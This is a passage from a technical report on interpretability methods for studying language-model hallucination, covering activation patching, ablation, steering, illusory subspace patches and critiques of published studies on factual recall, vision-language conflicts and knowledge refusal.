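Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat a patch that restores a behaviour as evidence of sufficiency and a patch that breaks it as evidence of necessity. In a study of hallucination, one patch can provide both kinds of evidence. If patching in the dated prompt's vector changes the answer to the undated prompt from Yangon to Naypyidaw, that vector was sufficient for the correct answer, and the vector it replaced was necessary for the false one. Both conclusions hold only for this pair of prompts and with the rest of the network as it was.

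A sufficient state may also just carry the result of earlier computation. In an imaginary circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output restores the answer without restoring the head, because that output already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Breaking either the head or the neuron destroys the answer. For the same reason, a patch at the last word in one of the highest layers would nearly always change Yangon to Naypyidaw, but would give little evidence of where the preference arose. Path patching is a more specific test because it lets the patched activation affect only one chosen later component.

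Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" to illustrate how the choice of prompts determines what patching traces. Patching from an Italian version traces information about the prompt's language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" traces information about the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces information about the requested attribute. For Myanmar, replacing "capital" with "largest city" would show how the model represents the question. This could be a good way to study the error if the model names Yangon because it confuses the capital with the largest city.

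### Ablation and scaling

A researcher could ablate the MLP in layer 20 at the word "called" by replacing its output with zero or, in mean ablation, with its average output. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero is not a special value in the network. If the log-odds of Yangon fall from 1.1 to 0.4, the MLP contributed 0.7 relative to the replacement value.

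This is evidence of necessity, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces the average activation, so mean ablation doesn't measure either kind of indirect effect. The evidence is also unspecific, because the MLP's output may carry more than the country to later layers, such as the fact that the text is English or that a city's name comes next. Backup components can also make up for part of the lost contribution, which lowers the measured effect. In a study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, backup components made up for about 70 percent of it. At that rate, a measured effect of 0.7 would mean an original contribution of about 2.3.

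Scaling is a graded version of ablation that researchers often use for single neurons. A neuron with activation $z$ and output weights $w$ adds $zw$ to the residual stream, and scaling it by $\alpha$ changes this to $\alpha zw$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 ablates the neuron, and setting it to 2 doubles its contribution. If the log-odds of Yangon rise steadily with $\alpha$, the neuron can push the model toward that answer. Reducing $\alpha$ below 1 tests whether the neuron's normal contribution is necessary, while large values test only what the neuron could do at activations it may never reach. Scaling has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero.

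Scaling measures a natural indirect effect only when it gives the neuron the activation it has under the other prompt. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2.0 under the undated prompt and 0.5 under the dated one. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 in the undated run then reduces the activation to 0.5, which is the same as patching in its value from the dated run.

### Adding or removing a direction

To find a steering direction $v$, a researcher can average the residual-stream vectors from many correctly answered prompts, subtract the average from many incorrectly answered ones, and rescale the difference to length one. Steering then replaces the vector $h$ with $h + cv$, where $c$ is the strength. If the model now answers Naypyidaw, adding $cv$ is sufficient to change the answer.

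The strength is usually a free choice, so steering has no fixed relation to an indirect effect. The exception is the strength that gives the vector the same component along $v$ as it has in the other run:

$$h(a) + \bigl[v \cdot h(a') - v \cdot h(a)\bigr]\,v.$$

This is a subspace patch. It copies one direction from the dated run and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged.

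Removing a direction replaces $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)v$. Researchers can make the removal permanent by editing the weights. Replacing a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $(I - vv^\top)W$ stops it from writing along $v$. Other components could still write along $v$, so researchers must edit every such matrix, and the initial token vectors, to keep the direction out of the stream. The edit tests whether the direction is necessary, but it applies to every prompt, including those for which the direction served another purpose.

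| Procedure | Value the mediator takes | Effect it estimates | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Clean value, in a run with a noised name | Pure indirect effect | Sufficiency for the traced answer |
| Patch from the false run into the true run | Value from the false run | Pure indirect effect | Sufficiency for the error |
| Patch from the true run into the false run | Value from the true run | Total indirect effect | Necessity for the error |
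| Zero or mean ablation | A fixed reference value | Neither | Necessity |
| Scaling a neuron | A multiple of its own value | Neither, unless the result matches another run | Necessity below 1, capacity above 1 |
| Steering | Its own value plus a chosen amount | Neither, unless the amount matches another run | Sufficiency |
| Removing a direction from the weights | Zero along the direction, on all prompts | Neither | Necessity |

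### Noise, unknown names and repeated sampling

To study hallucination, researchers need some runs that end in true answers and some that don't. They can get both kinds by adding noise to a name, replacing a known name with an unknown one, or sampling several answers to one prompt.

Noise makes the model lose information about Myanmar, but it also disrupts how the network works. Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect of restoring MLPs was two to five times as large when they added noise to the subject as when they replaced it with a similar subject. In the task with Mary and John, the heads that copy the right name normally give it an average attention weight of 0.58, but under noise they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally steer this attention fully recovered the answer after a swap of names, but recovered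 it only about halfway after noise.

Noise doesn't always produce sharper peaks, and Zhang and Nanda found the reverse for some arithmetic in another model. Meng and colleagues describe their results as robust to different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to answer correctly. Another problem for studying hallucination is that a noised vector for "Myanmar" isn't the vector of an obscure country, and the model may treat it quite differently from a name it has never learned anything about.

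Replacing the name avoids this problem. A researcher could compare Myanmar with an invented country such as Velmoria, but the two names differ in more than whether the model knows the capital. Myanmar appears much more often in the training text. "Velmoria" may suggest a fantasy novel, in which inventing a capital is appropriate. The invented name probably also takes more tokens, so the positions in the two prompts no longer line up. Velmoria has no true capital to use in the log-odds, so the researcher has to measure a different outcome, such as whether the model declines to answer.

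Obscure real people would be a better choice than invented countries, although famous and obscure people may differ in profession, nationality and period. Researchers can match names on these characteristics and on token count. They could also compare two facts about the same person, one the model knows and one it doesn't, which would hold fame constant but change the wording of the question. Interaction is also a concern when the two prompts differ greatly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the pure and total indirect effects ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. When they replaced all the names in the task with Mary and John, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15.

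Repeated sampling holds fame, topic and the wording of the prompt constant. Because the activations up to the end of the prompt are also the same in every draw, comparing draws can't show which state made "Yangon" likely. It works well for measuring how a written "Yangon" affects the rest of the answer, because the software assigns the token at random with known probabilities, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments. It doesn't work for questions the model always gets wrong. Truth and wording still vary together, since the false draws contain "Yangon" and the true ones contain "Naypyidaw".

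### States the model would never produce

Many interventions put the network into a state that no text would produce. Its response may then reflect how the later layers happen to handle an unfamiliar input. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three methods for this problem: patching along an average difference, replacing activations with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and patching a learned subspace. With all three, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other, even though such methods often change the model's behaviour in the intended way.

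Distance alone doesn't invalidate a result, because some of the change may lie in directions that later layers ignore. But the same freedom can make a patch misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network. From an input $x$, it computes three hidden numbers and an output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Here $h_3$ carries the input to the output. $h_1$ also copies the input but doesn't affect the output. $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't. Suppose a researcher patches a run with input 3 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, using a run with input 5 as the source. The hidden numbers change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 5, as if the patch had replaced $h_3$. This happens because the patch adds half of the difference in $h_1$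 between the two runs to $h_2$. If the researcher instead copies both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full, the hidden numbers are (5, 0, 3) and the output stays at 3.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired answer, in this case the wrong name. The table shows the percentage by which each patch at the last token reduced the log-odds of the right name, where 100 percent brings them to zero.

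| Patched part | Hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, "disconnected" means the component that its output matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, it means the component that the name-copying heads don't use to compute where to attend. The direction in the residual stream passes the test because its effect hardly depends on the disconnected component and roughly agrees with the effect of the whole state. The direction in the MLP meets neither condition. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

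They found similar directions for factual recall, including some that make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when patched. These effects also disappeared without the disconnected component. The result is relevant to edits that insert new facts, because removing a direction from an MLP's hidden activations is equivalent to a small edit of its output matrix. Hase and colleagues (2023) had found that such edits can work in layers where the fact doesn't appear to be stored, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was.

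### Whether a dormant path is an illusion

Wu and colleagues disputed the dormant-path interpretation in a 2024 reply (noted in Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*). Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network. Rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal, and the other two become the disconnected and dormant directions. But Makelov and colleagues argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

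The paper also discusses another reading of its results, in which the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out. Patching one of them would then reveal a signal that was already there. The paper calls this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

Tanyel and Ayvaz approach the problem through the sizes of the effects. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the states in the two runs and $g$ the gradient of the log-odds, meaning how sensitive they are to each number in the state. If the change is small enough to treat as linear, then for any complete set of directions $d_i$ of length one at right angles to each other,

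$$g \cdot \Delta = \sum_i (g \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta).$$

The left side is the effect of patching the whole state, and each term on the right is the effect of patching one direction. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the combined effect of the remaining directions has the opposite sign. In the tiny network, patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds 2 to the output and patching along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ subtracts 2, so patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has no effect.

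Training that rewards a larger effect will tend to find directions that have more effect than replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, one learned direction just before the output moved the verdict on film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of the whole input instead of exceeding it, the learned effects came close to that target across fourteen models. This doesn't settle whether cancelling signals are real mechanisms. But for a study of mediation, the effect of the whole state is the better measure of what a location carries from one run to the other, and any larger effect needs separate evidence.

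### Log-odds and written answers

Intervening on the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the log-odds in favour of the right name, but the wrong name overtook it in only 4.2 percent of cases. The log-odds started at about 3.5, so halving them still leaves the right name well ahead. A patch can likewise weaken a false answer and still leave it more probable than the right one. If a patch lowers the log-odds of Yangon from 1.1 to 0.1, software that always picks the most probable token will still write "Yangon". Software that samples will write it less often, because Yangon's share of the two cities' combined probability falls from 75 to 52 percent.

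Small effects still matter for finding causes. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects this small could together reverse an answer that none reverses alone.

Damage to the model goes unnoticed if it leaves the log-odds unchanged, and can look like a correction if it lowers them. The false answer usually starts with a high probability, so a patch that makes all tokens more equally likely will lower it. If Yangon and Naypyidaw both end up at 0.001, the log-odds fall from 1.1 to 0, even though Naypyidaw, the true answer, has become less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. Researchers can also measure the change in the whole distribution over tokens and check that the model still writes fluent text.

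The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda swapped names in prompts to GPT-2 XL and found that the effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by log-odds.

### Controls

In the earlier worked example, patching the dated prompt's vector at "Myanmar" into the undated run lowered the log-odds of Yangon from 3 to 1. To find out what caused the fall, a researcher can patch other vectors into the same place. The results might be:

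| Vector placed at the country's name in the undated run | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Its own vector | 0 |
| From "Since 2006 the capital of Myanmar…", which the model completes correctly | −2.0 |
| From "In Asia the capital of Myanmar…", which it also completes with Yangon | −0.3 |
| From "Since 2006 the capital of Peru…", which it completes correctly | −1.2 |
| Its own vector plus a random change of the same length as the dated patch | −0.2 |

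A nonzero result in the first row would point to a bug in the code. The patch from "In Asia" connects two runs that both give wrong answers, and its small effect suggests that adding an opening phrase isn't enough to explain the fall. The vector from Peru is more troubling because it contains nothing about Naypyidaw yet produces more than half of the effect, probably by removing the association between Myanmar and Yangon. The researcher would want to see the probability of Naypyidaw rise with the dated vector but not with Peru's.

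Random changes are a fairly weak control because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction the model uses. Makelov and colleagues give a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. A stricter control for a steering vector is to shuffle the "true" and "false" labels among the prompts, recompute the difference of averages and rescale it to the original vector's length. For a neuron, the controls should be other neurons from the same layer with similar activations and output weights, since scaling a neuron that is nearly always inactive will have no effect.

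A study should report the unpatched results for both prompts alongside every patched result, whichever direction the patch runs. If the unpatched log-odds differ by only 0.2 between the prompts, a patch that moves the log-odds by 0.1 accounts for half of the total effect, but that total effect is very small.

Choosing the location with the largest measured effect also tends to overstate that effect. Suppose a researcher patches all 256 residual-stream vectors that a 32-layer model computes for the Myanmar prompt, none of them has any effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If the estimates were independent, the largest would still be about 0.28 on average. The real figure would be somewhat lower because neighbouring layers give similar results. To avoid this error, a researcher should choose the location on one set of prompts and report its effect on another. For learned directions,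 the new prompts should also differ in form. Makelov and colleagues tested theirs on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that directions trained on only a few names could overfit.

An intervention that corrects false answers also has to be tested on questions the model already answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and steering along a direction corrects 10 of the 40 errors but makes 9 of the 60 correct answers wrong. The model gains only one correct answer overall. The direction clearly affects which answer the model gives, but this result doesn't show that its effect is specific to false answers.

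## Missing knowledge and wrong selection in factual recall

A model that names Yangon as the capital of Myanmar may never have learned that the capital is Naypyidaw, or it may have learned this, retrieved both cities and then selected the wrong one. Simhi and colleagues used the model's answers to separate the first kind of error, which they call HK⁻, from the second, HK⁺. Yu and colleagues used activation patching to test their claim that the two failures occur in different parts of the network.

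### The recall pathway

The claim builds on research into correct answers, which treats a fact as a subject (Myanmar), a relation (capital) and an object (Naypyidaw). Causal tracing by Meng and colleagues had pointed to MLPs at the last token of the subject. Geva and colleagues (2023) then divided recall into three steps, which *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises. For the Myanmar prompt, the steps would be:

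1. MLPs add attributes of the country, such as its continent, languages and cities, to the residual stream at "Myanmar".
2. Information about the relation, here "capital", moves to the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position query "Myanmar" and copy the attribute that fits the relation.

Yu and colleagues reduce factual recall to two steps: MLPs enrich the subject's representation, and attention heads in higher layers extract the answer. If enrichment fails, the heads have nothing useful to copy. If only extraction fails, the right answer is available but the heads copy something else.

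### Dividing errors with a one percent threshold

Yu and colleagues took about 80,000 prompts from ParaRel, a collection of factual sentences with the last word missing, such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is". They kept only relations with a single right answer. Their appendix lists 12 relations and 9,543 queries, so the 80,000 prompts probably contain about eight wordings of each fact.

They tested three open models with six to seven billion parameters: Pythia, GPT-J and a Llama-2 model trained to follow instructions. They took the model's most probable token starting with a capital letter as its answer, and counted it as a hallucination if the right answer didn't begin with that token. They dropped prompts for which none of the model's 50 most probable tokens started with a capital letter.

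To divide the errors, they applied the logit lens to the MLP output at the subject's last token in every layer. They called an error an extraction hallucination if the right answer ranked in the top one percent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, and an enrichment hallucination otherwise. One percent is 320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for the other two models.

| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
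| Prompts kept | 50,682 | 41,387 | 32,477 |
| Correct answers | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors, as a share of all errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, as a share of all errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The vast majority of correct answers also passed the threshold, which suggests that it measures something relevant to recall. But the threshold is lenient, because an answer needs to pass in only one of 28 or 32 layers. An answer whose rank was random and independent in each layer would pass about a quarter of the time. In practice, neighbouring layers tend to agree, which would make chance passes rarer, but common country names may rank fairly high for almost any subject. A useful control would be to check how often a wrong object of the same kind passes, such as another country's capital.

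In many prompts, including the one about Victor Horta, the relation comes before the subject, so attention may have carried "mother tongue" to the name's position before the MLPs there respond. A high rank for "Dutch" could then reflect some selection as well as retrieval, which means the two steps aren't cleanly separate.

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J makes more enrichment errors because it contains less world knowledge than more recent models. However, Pythia answered a slightly smaller share of its prompts correctly and had less than half GPT-J's share of enrichment errors. The difference could also arise because the logit lens decodes GPT-J's MLPs less accurately. They acknowledge that the lens only approximates what a component encodes, particularly in early layers.

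Some of the labels are also doubtful. The paper's main example of an extraction error is Llama-2 completing "Vladimir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia", and a table gives the true answer as Germany. Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right. Another prompt reads "Korrespodent is formed in", and the expected answer is Ukraine. Llama-2 gave "April", which Yu and colleagues count as an enrichment error. A month is a reasonable continuation of "formed in", so the model may have been completing a sentence about when Korrespodent was formed, not where. These are two of the six examples that the paper presents as random draws, and six is too few to estimate how common such problems are.

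### Which effect the patching measured

The patching experiment adapts the three runs of causal tracing. It uses the same log-odds as before, $\log\,[p(o')/p(o)]$, where $o$ is the right answer and $o'$ is the false one. This value is $y$ in the first, normal run, $y'$ in the second, which adds noise to the subject's name, and $y''$ in the third, which keeps the noise but restores one internal state from the first run. The researchers kept only noise that moved the model towards the right answer.

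Yu and colleagues describe the third run as inserting a state from the hallucinating run into the supposedly truthful one. Comparing it with the second run would give the pure indirect effect. But they then say that overwriting a state with one from a truthful run should make the model more factual. That patch goes in the opposite direction and would give the total indirect effect. Their formula for the indirect effect, $y'' - y$, compares the third run with the first.

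The earlier worked example shows how much this matters. Its log-odds were 3 in the normal run, −1 in the baseline run, and 0.5 and 1 in the two patched runs.

| Reading of the procedure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the hallucinating state and compare with the noised run | 0.5 − (−1) | 1.5 |
| Insert the truthful state and measure the fall from the normal run | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| Insert the hallucinating state and apply the printed formula | 0.5 − 3 | −2.5 |

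The printed formula would give −4 for a state that has no effect and 0 for one that carries the whole effect. Since the scales of the published heat maps start at zero, the researchers probably computed one of the first two quantities. These two quantities can still rank components very differently, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for attention heads. The version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics has the same ambiguity.

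A second problem is the threshold used to select the noise. According to the main text, the researchers kept noise that brought the log-ratio below 1, so that the right answer became more probable than the false one. That requires a log-ratio below 0. At a log-ratio of 1, the false answer is still about 2.7 times as probable.

The appendix describes a looser rule, which accepts any noise that lowers the log-ratio. It reports that the accepted noise lowered the average log-ratio from 11.7 to 2.3. Numbers that are all below 1 can't average 2.3, so the experiment probably used the looser rule. At 2.3, the false answer is still about ten times as probable as the right one, so the average "truthful" run was wrong and the experiment mostly compared strong errors with weaker ones.

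Noise also can't supply a fact that the model lacks, and scrambling the name of a subject it has learned almost nothing about leaves it with even less information. The log-ratio can still fall, either because the noise removes whatever supported the false answer or because the right answer is a common word that the model favours when it can't identify the subject. For enrichment errors, the patching can therefore show that some states support the false answer, but not that missing knowledge in those states caused the error.

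### The layer pattern

In all three models, Yu and colleagues found that the largest effects for enrichment errors came from MLPs in lower layers at the subject's last token, while the largest effects for extraction errors came from attention in upper layers at the last position of the prompt. Random mislabelling would tend to blur this contrast, so the two groups of errors seem to differ internally.

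The effects were fairly small, since the heat map scales go up to only about 1.5, while the noise changed the log-ratio by 9.4 on average. The researchers also reported results for MLPs only at the subject and for attention only at the last position, so they could not have found, for example, that MLPs matter more than attention at the last position. Information about the subject can reach the last position only through attention, so upper-layer attention may have a large effect on correct answers too. Applying the same patches to correct answers would show whether the pattern is specific to errors.

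Some evidence for distinguishing enrichment errors from extraction errors doesn't depend on patching. Adding noise failed to make the model prefer the right answer 86 percent of the time for enrichment errors, but only 45 percent of the time for extraction errors. We would expect this difference if the model scores the right answer almost as high as the false one in extraction errors. The subjects of extraction errors also had stronger associations with both the right and the false object, measured by the similarity of their input vectors.

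Yu and colleagues state in both their preprint and the published version that the models were less certain when they made enrichment errors. A third comparison, of average entropy, contradicts this. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so higher entropy means less certainty. The table in both versions gives an average of 4.54 for enrichment errors and 4.76 for extraction errors. Either the statement is wrong or the columns are swapped, and in any case the difference is small.

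Behavioural studies also give reasons to consider both causes. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models recall scholarly references better when the models are larger and when the topic appears more often in the training data. Model size and topic frequency together explained about 60 percent of the variance across 16 models. Rare topics may be absent from the weights, as the missing-knowledge account requires, but a model could also have stored them in a form that is hard to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys? Recall Is the Bottleneck for Parametric Factuality* (2026) favours the retrieval explanation.

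### Fine-tuning on the right answers

Yu and colleagues also developed a training method from their account. They took questions that each model had answered wrongly and trained it further to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} - \sum_{l=20}^{25} \log p_m^{(l)}(o \mid x) - \sum_{l=20}^{25} \log \frac{p_a^{(l)}(o \mid x)}{p_a^{(l)}(o' \mid x)}.$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the question and its right answer. In the other two, $p_m^{(l)}$ and $p_a^{(l)}$ are the probabilities that the logit lens reads from the MLP and attention outputs of layer $l$. The second term rewards MLPs for promoting the right answer, and the third rewards attention for promoting it over the false one.

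On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the method raised Llama-2's accuracy on paraphrases of the training questions to 47.6 percent, compared with 41.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-2 also kept 95.5 percent of the answers it had previously got right, compared with 82.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Pythia and GPT-J improved on the paraphrases by about nine points over ordinary fine-tuning.

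They don't test mediation, though, because the training supplied the right answers, and a model can learn an answer this way whatever caused its original mistake. Layers 20 to 25 are also in the upper part of all three networks, while the patching had traced enrichment errors to MLPs in lower layers. Yu and colleagues chose these layers because the logit lens showed most information about the right answer there.

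A closer test would apply the same loss to other layers and train on the two kinds of error separately. If the account is right, the MLP term should mainly reduce enrichment errors and the attention term should mainly reduce extraction errors.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Even that test could mislead, because the best place to change an answer may not be the place that produced it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues that makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false object. They edited each fact in several layers and measured how far the probability of the new object rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. They compared this score with the result of causal tracing at the same layer.

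Tracing effects were a poor guide to where to edit GPT-J. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

One limitation is that the edits nearly always worked, with an average score above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right object after noise had obscured the subject. On this task, tracing predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

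One explanation is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. An edited MLP can therefore write a strong enough representation of the new object at the subject's position to outweigh what other layers add there, provided later heads still read from that position. An edit could also activate a dormant direction of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe.

Causal tracing measures which states can restore an answer. Hase and colleagues edited weights to test which ones can override it, so their result doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where the model retrieves a fact.

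### The commitment layer

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, try to find the depth at which a wrong selection becomes settled. In one example, a prompt mentions a bank and a river, but the small model Qwen3-0.6B answers as if the bank were a financial one. At each layer, they apply the logit lens at the answer position and take the highest-scoring words. They sort these into words that fit the intended meaning, such as "water", and words that fit the competing one, such as "money". Their score is

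$$\text{CAS}^{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{ctx}}} |a^{\ell}(v)|}{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{ctx}} \cup V_{\text{nonctx}}} |a^{\ell}(v)|},$$

where $a^{\ell}(v)$ is the cosine similarity between the state at layer $\ell$ and the output vector for word $v$. $V_{\text{ctx}}$ contains the words that fit the intended meaning and $V_{\text{nonctx}}$ the others. Once the score has fallen below 0.8, the commitment layer is the first layer after which it stays low until the end.

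Bhatia and colleagues describe the model as effectively locked in from this layer on. The score doesn't recover in that run by definition, which leaves open whether later layers could still change the answer. A researcher could test this by blocking attention to "river" in all layers after the commitment layer. If the answer is settled, the block should not affect it. Blocking attention to "river" in earlier layers should affect the answer on prompts where the model normally uses the word.

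The main evidence for the score is its correlation of −0.863 with errors in the final layer. This result calls for caution because a measure taken at that layer is close to a measure of the answer itself, and because an earlier version of the paper reported the same correlation for a different score.

The method also draws arrows between concepts. To calculate an arrow from "river" to "water", the researchers find the prompt token that most supports "river", replace it with an unrelated one, and measure how much the final probability of "water" drops. Because this intervention changes the prompt, the arrow measures the effect of a prompt word on the output. It does not test any internal state as a mediator, even though the arrows look like steps in a causal chain.

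### Errors when the right answer is in the input

It is hard to establish that a model has the right answer in factual recall, but easier when the answer is in the prompt or an image. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that counts the letter "r" in "strawberry" by writing out the letters with a running total. The final answer is right for short counts, but the model answers 6 when the written working reaches 20 steps and 8 when it reaches 30. The paper reports that the working was correct throughout, so the model failed to use information it had already written.

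Models that process both images and text allow a similar test when a question contradicts the picture, for example by asking about an object that isn't there. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied five such models with seven to eight billion parameters. The researchers ran each image with a misleading question and with a neutral one, then patched each attention head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run. In this report's terms, this measures the total indirect effect of the misleading premise through that head.

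Some heads promoted the false answer and others suppressed it. The promoting effects were on average about 1.5 times as large in total, but were spread over more heads. The top five heads accounted for 27 percent of the suppressing effect and only 14 percent of the promoting effect.

Jiang and colleagues then set groups of heads to zero while the models wrote answers to new questions. Removing driving heads lowered the hallucination rate in all five models, for example from 69 to 43 percent in InternVL3, and removing resisting heads raised it. Removing the same number of random heads made little difference. The random heads came from all layers, but the driving heads were mostly in middle and deep layers, so random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter control. Removing driving heads also affected some ordinary answers. Even when the researchers removed them only after a probe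 had detected a conflict, InternVL3's accuracy on neutral questions fell from 73.5 to 68.8 percent.

This is better evidence for wrong selection than the study by Yu and colleagues, because the direction of the patch is clear and the two prompts are natural. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that ablating a few heads makes models copy false prompts less often and correct them more often. However, the heads that favour a user's false premise over an image may not be the ones that favour Yangon over Naypyidaw when the prompt contains neither city.

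Other experiments with images are less informative about errors. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), researchers replaced a model's states for a picture of an object in an unusual colour with its states for a picture of the object in its usual colour, and the model's answer changed to the usual colour. They replaced the states at every position, which guaranteed the change.

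Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added noise to 500 photographs and restored one kind of internal state at a time. When the model was asked whether a certain object was present, restoring attention outputs at the last token in middle layers recovered much of the probability of "yes". But every object asked about was in the picture, so the experiment traced correct answers. Studying hallucination this way would require tracing a "yes" about an object that isn't there, and noise can't remove an object the image never contained.

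## Recognising an unknown name and declining to answer

Studies of factual recall usually compare a false answer with the true one, but a model can also decline to answer because it lacks the information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, call this "knowledge refusal" to distinguish it from safety refusals. They hypothesise that a model represents whether it knows a person or thing, and that this recognition state affects whether it answers or declines. The treatment is then the name in the question, the mediator is the recognition state, and the outcome is whether the model refuses. The log-odds of Yangon against Naypyidaw can't measure this outcome, because a refusal such as "I don't have that information" begins with neither city.

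### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues collected the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They tested whether each model could recall attributes of each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the rest.

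They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong because a model can guess an attribute, such as the country of a German-sounding town. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a name as recognised only if the model produces a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed.

The next step was to find sparse autoencoder features that respond to one group of names and not the other. For each feature $j$ and entity type $t$, let $f$ be the share of names on whose last token the feature is active. The score for an unknown-entity feature is

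$$s_j = \min_t \bigl(f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}\bigr),$$

and the score for a known-entity feature reverses the subtraction. Taking the minimum over the four types favours features that work for all of them. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded features that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, one feature responds to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

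On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53 percent of titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature was active for 6, 22 and 13 percent, respectively. The features distinguish new titles from familiar ones, but with many misses.

The known-entity and unknown-entity features might simply respond to how predictable a token is, since the pieces of a famous name are easy to predict. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and consider the correlations negligible. In Gemma 2 2B, they were 0.067 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature. However, the known-entity feature is active on only 0.6 percent of tokens, and a feature this rare can't correlate strongly with something that varies across all tokens. If we treat it as either on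 or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens that activate it are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Predictability may therefore partly explain when the known-entity feature is active, but apparently not when the unknown-entity feature is.

### Steering with the features and removing them

Ferrando and colleagues tested the effect on refusals in the chat versions of the models, which developers had trained to decline some questions. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and searched the responses for common refusal phrases. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B refused some of the questions. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse almost all questions about each of the four entity types. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly.

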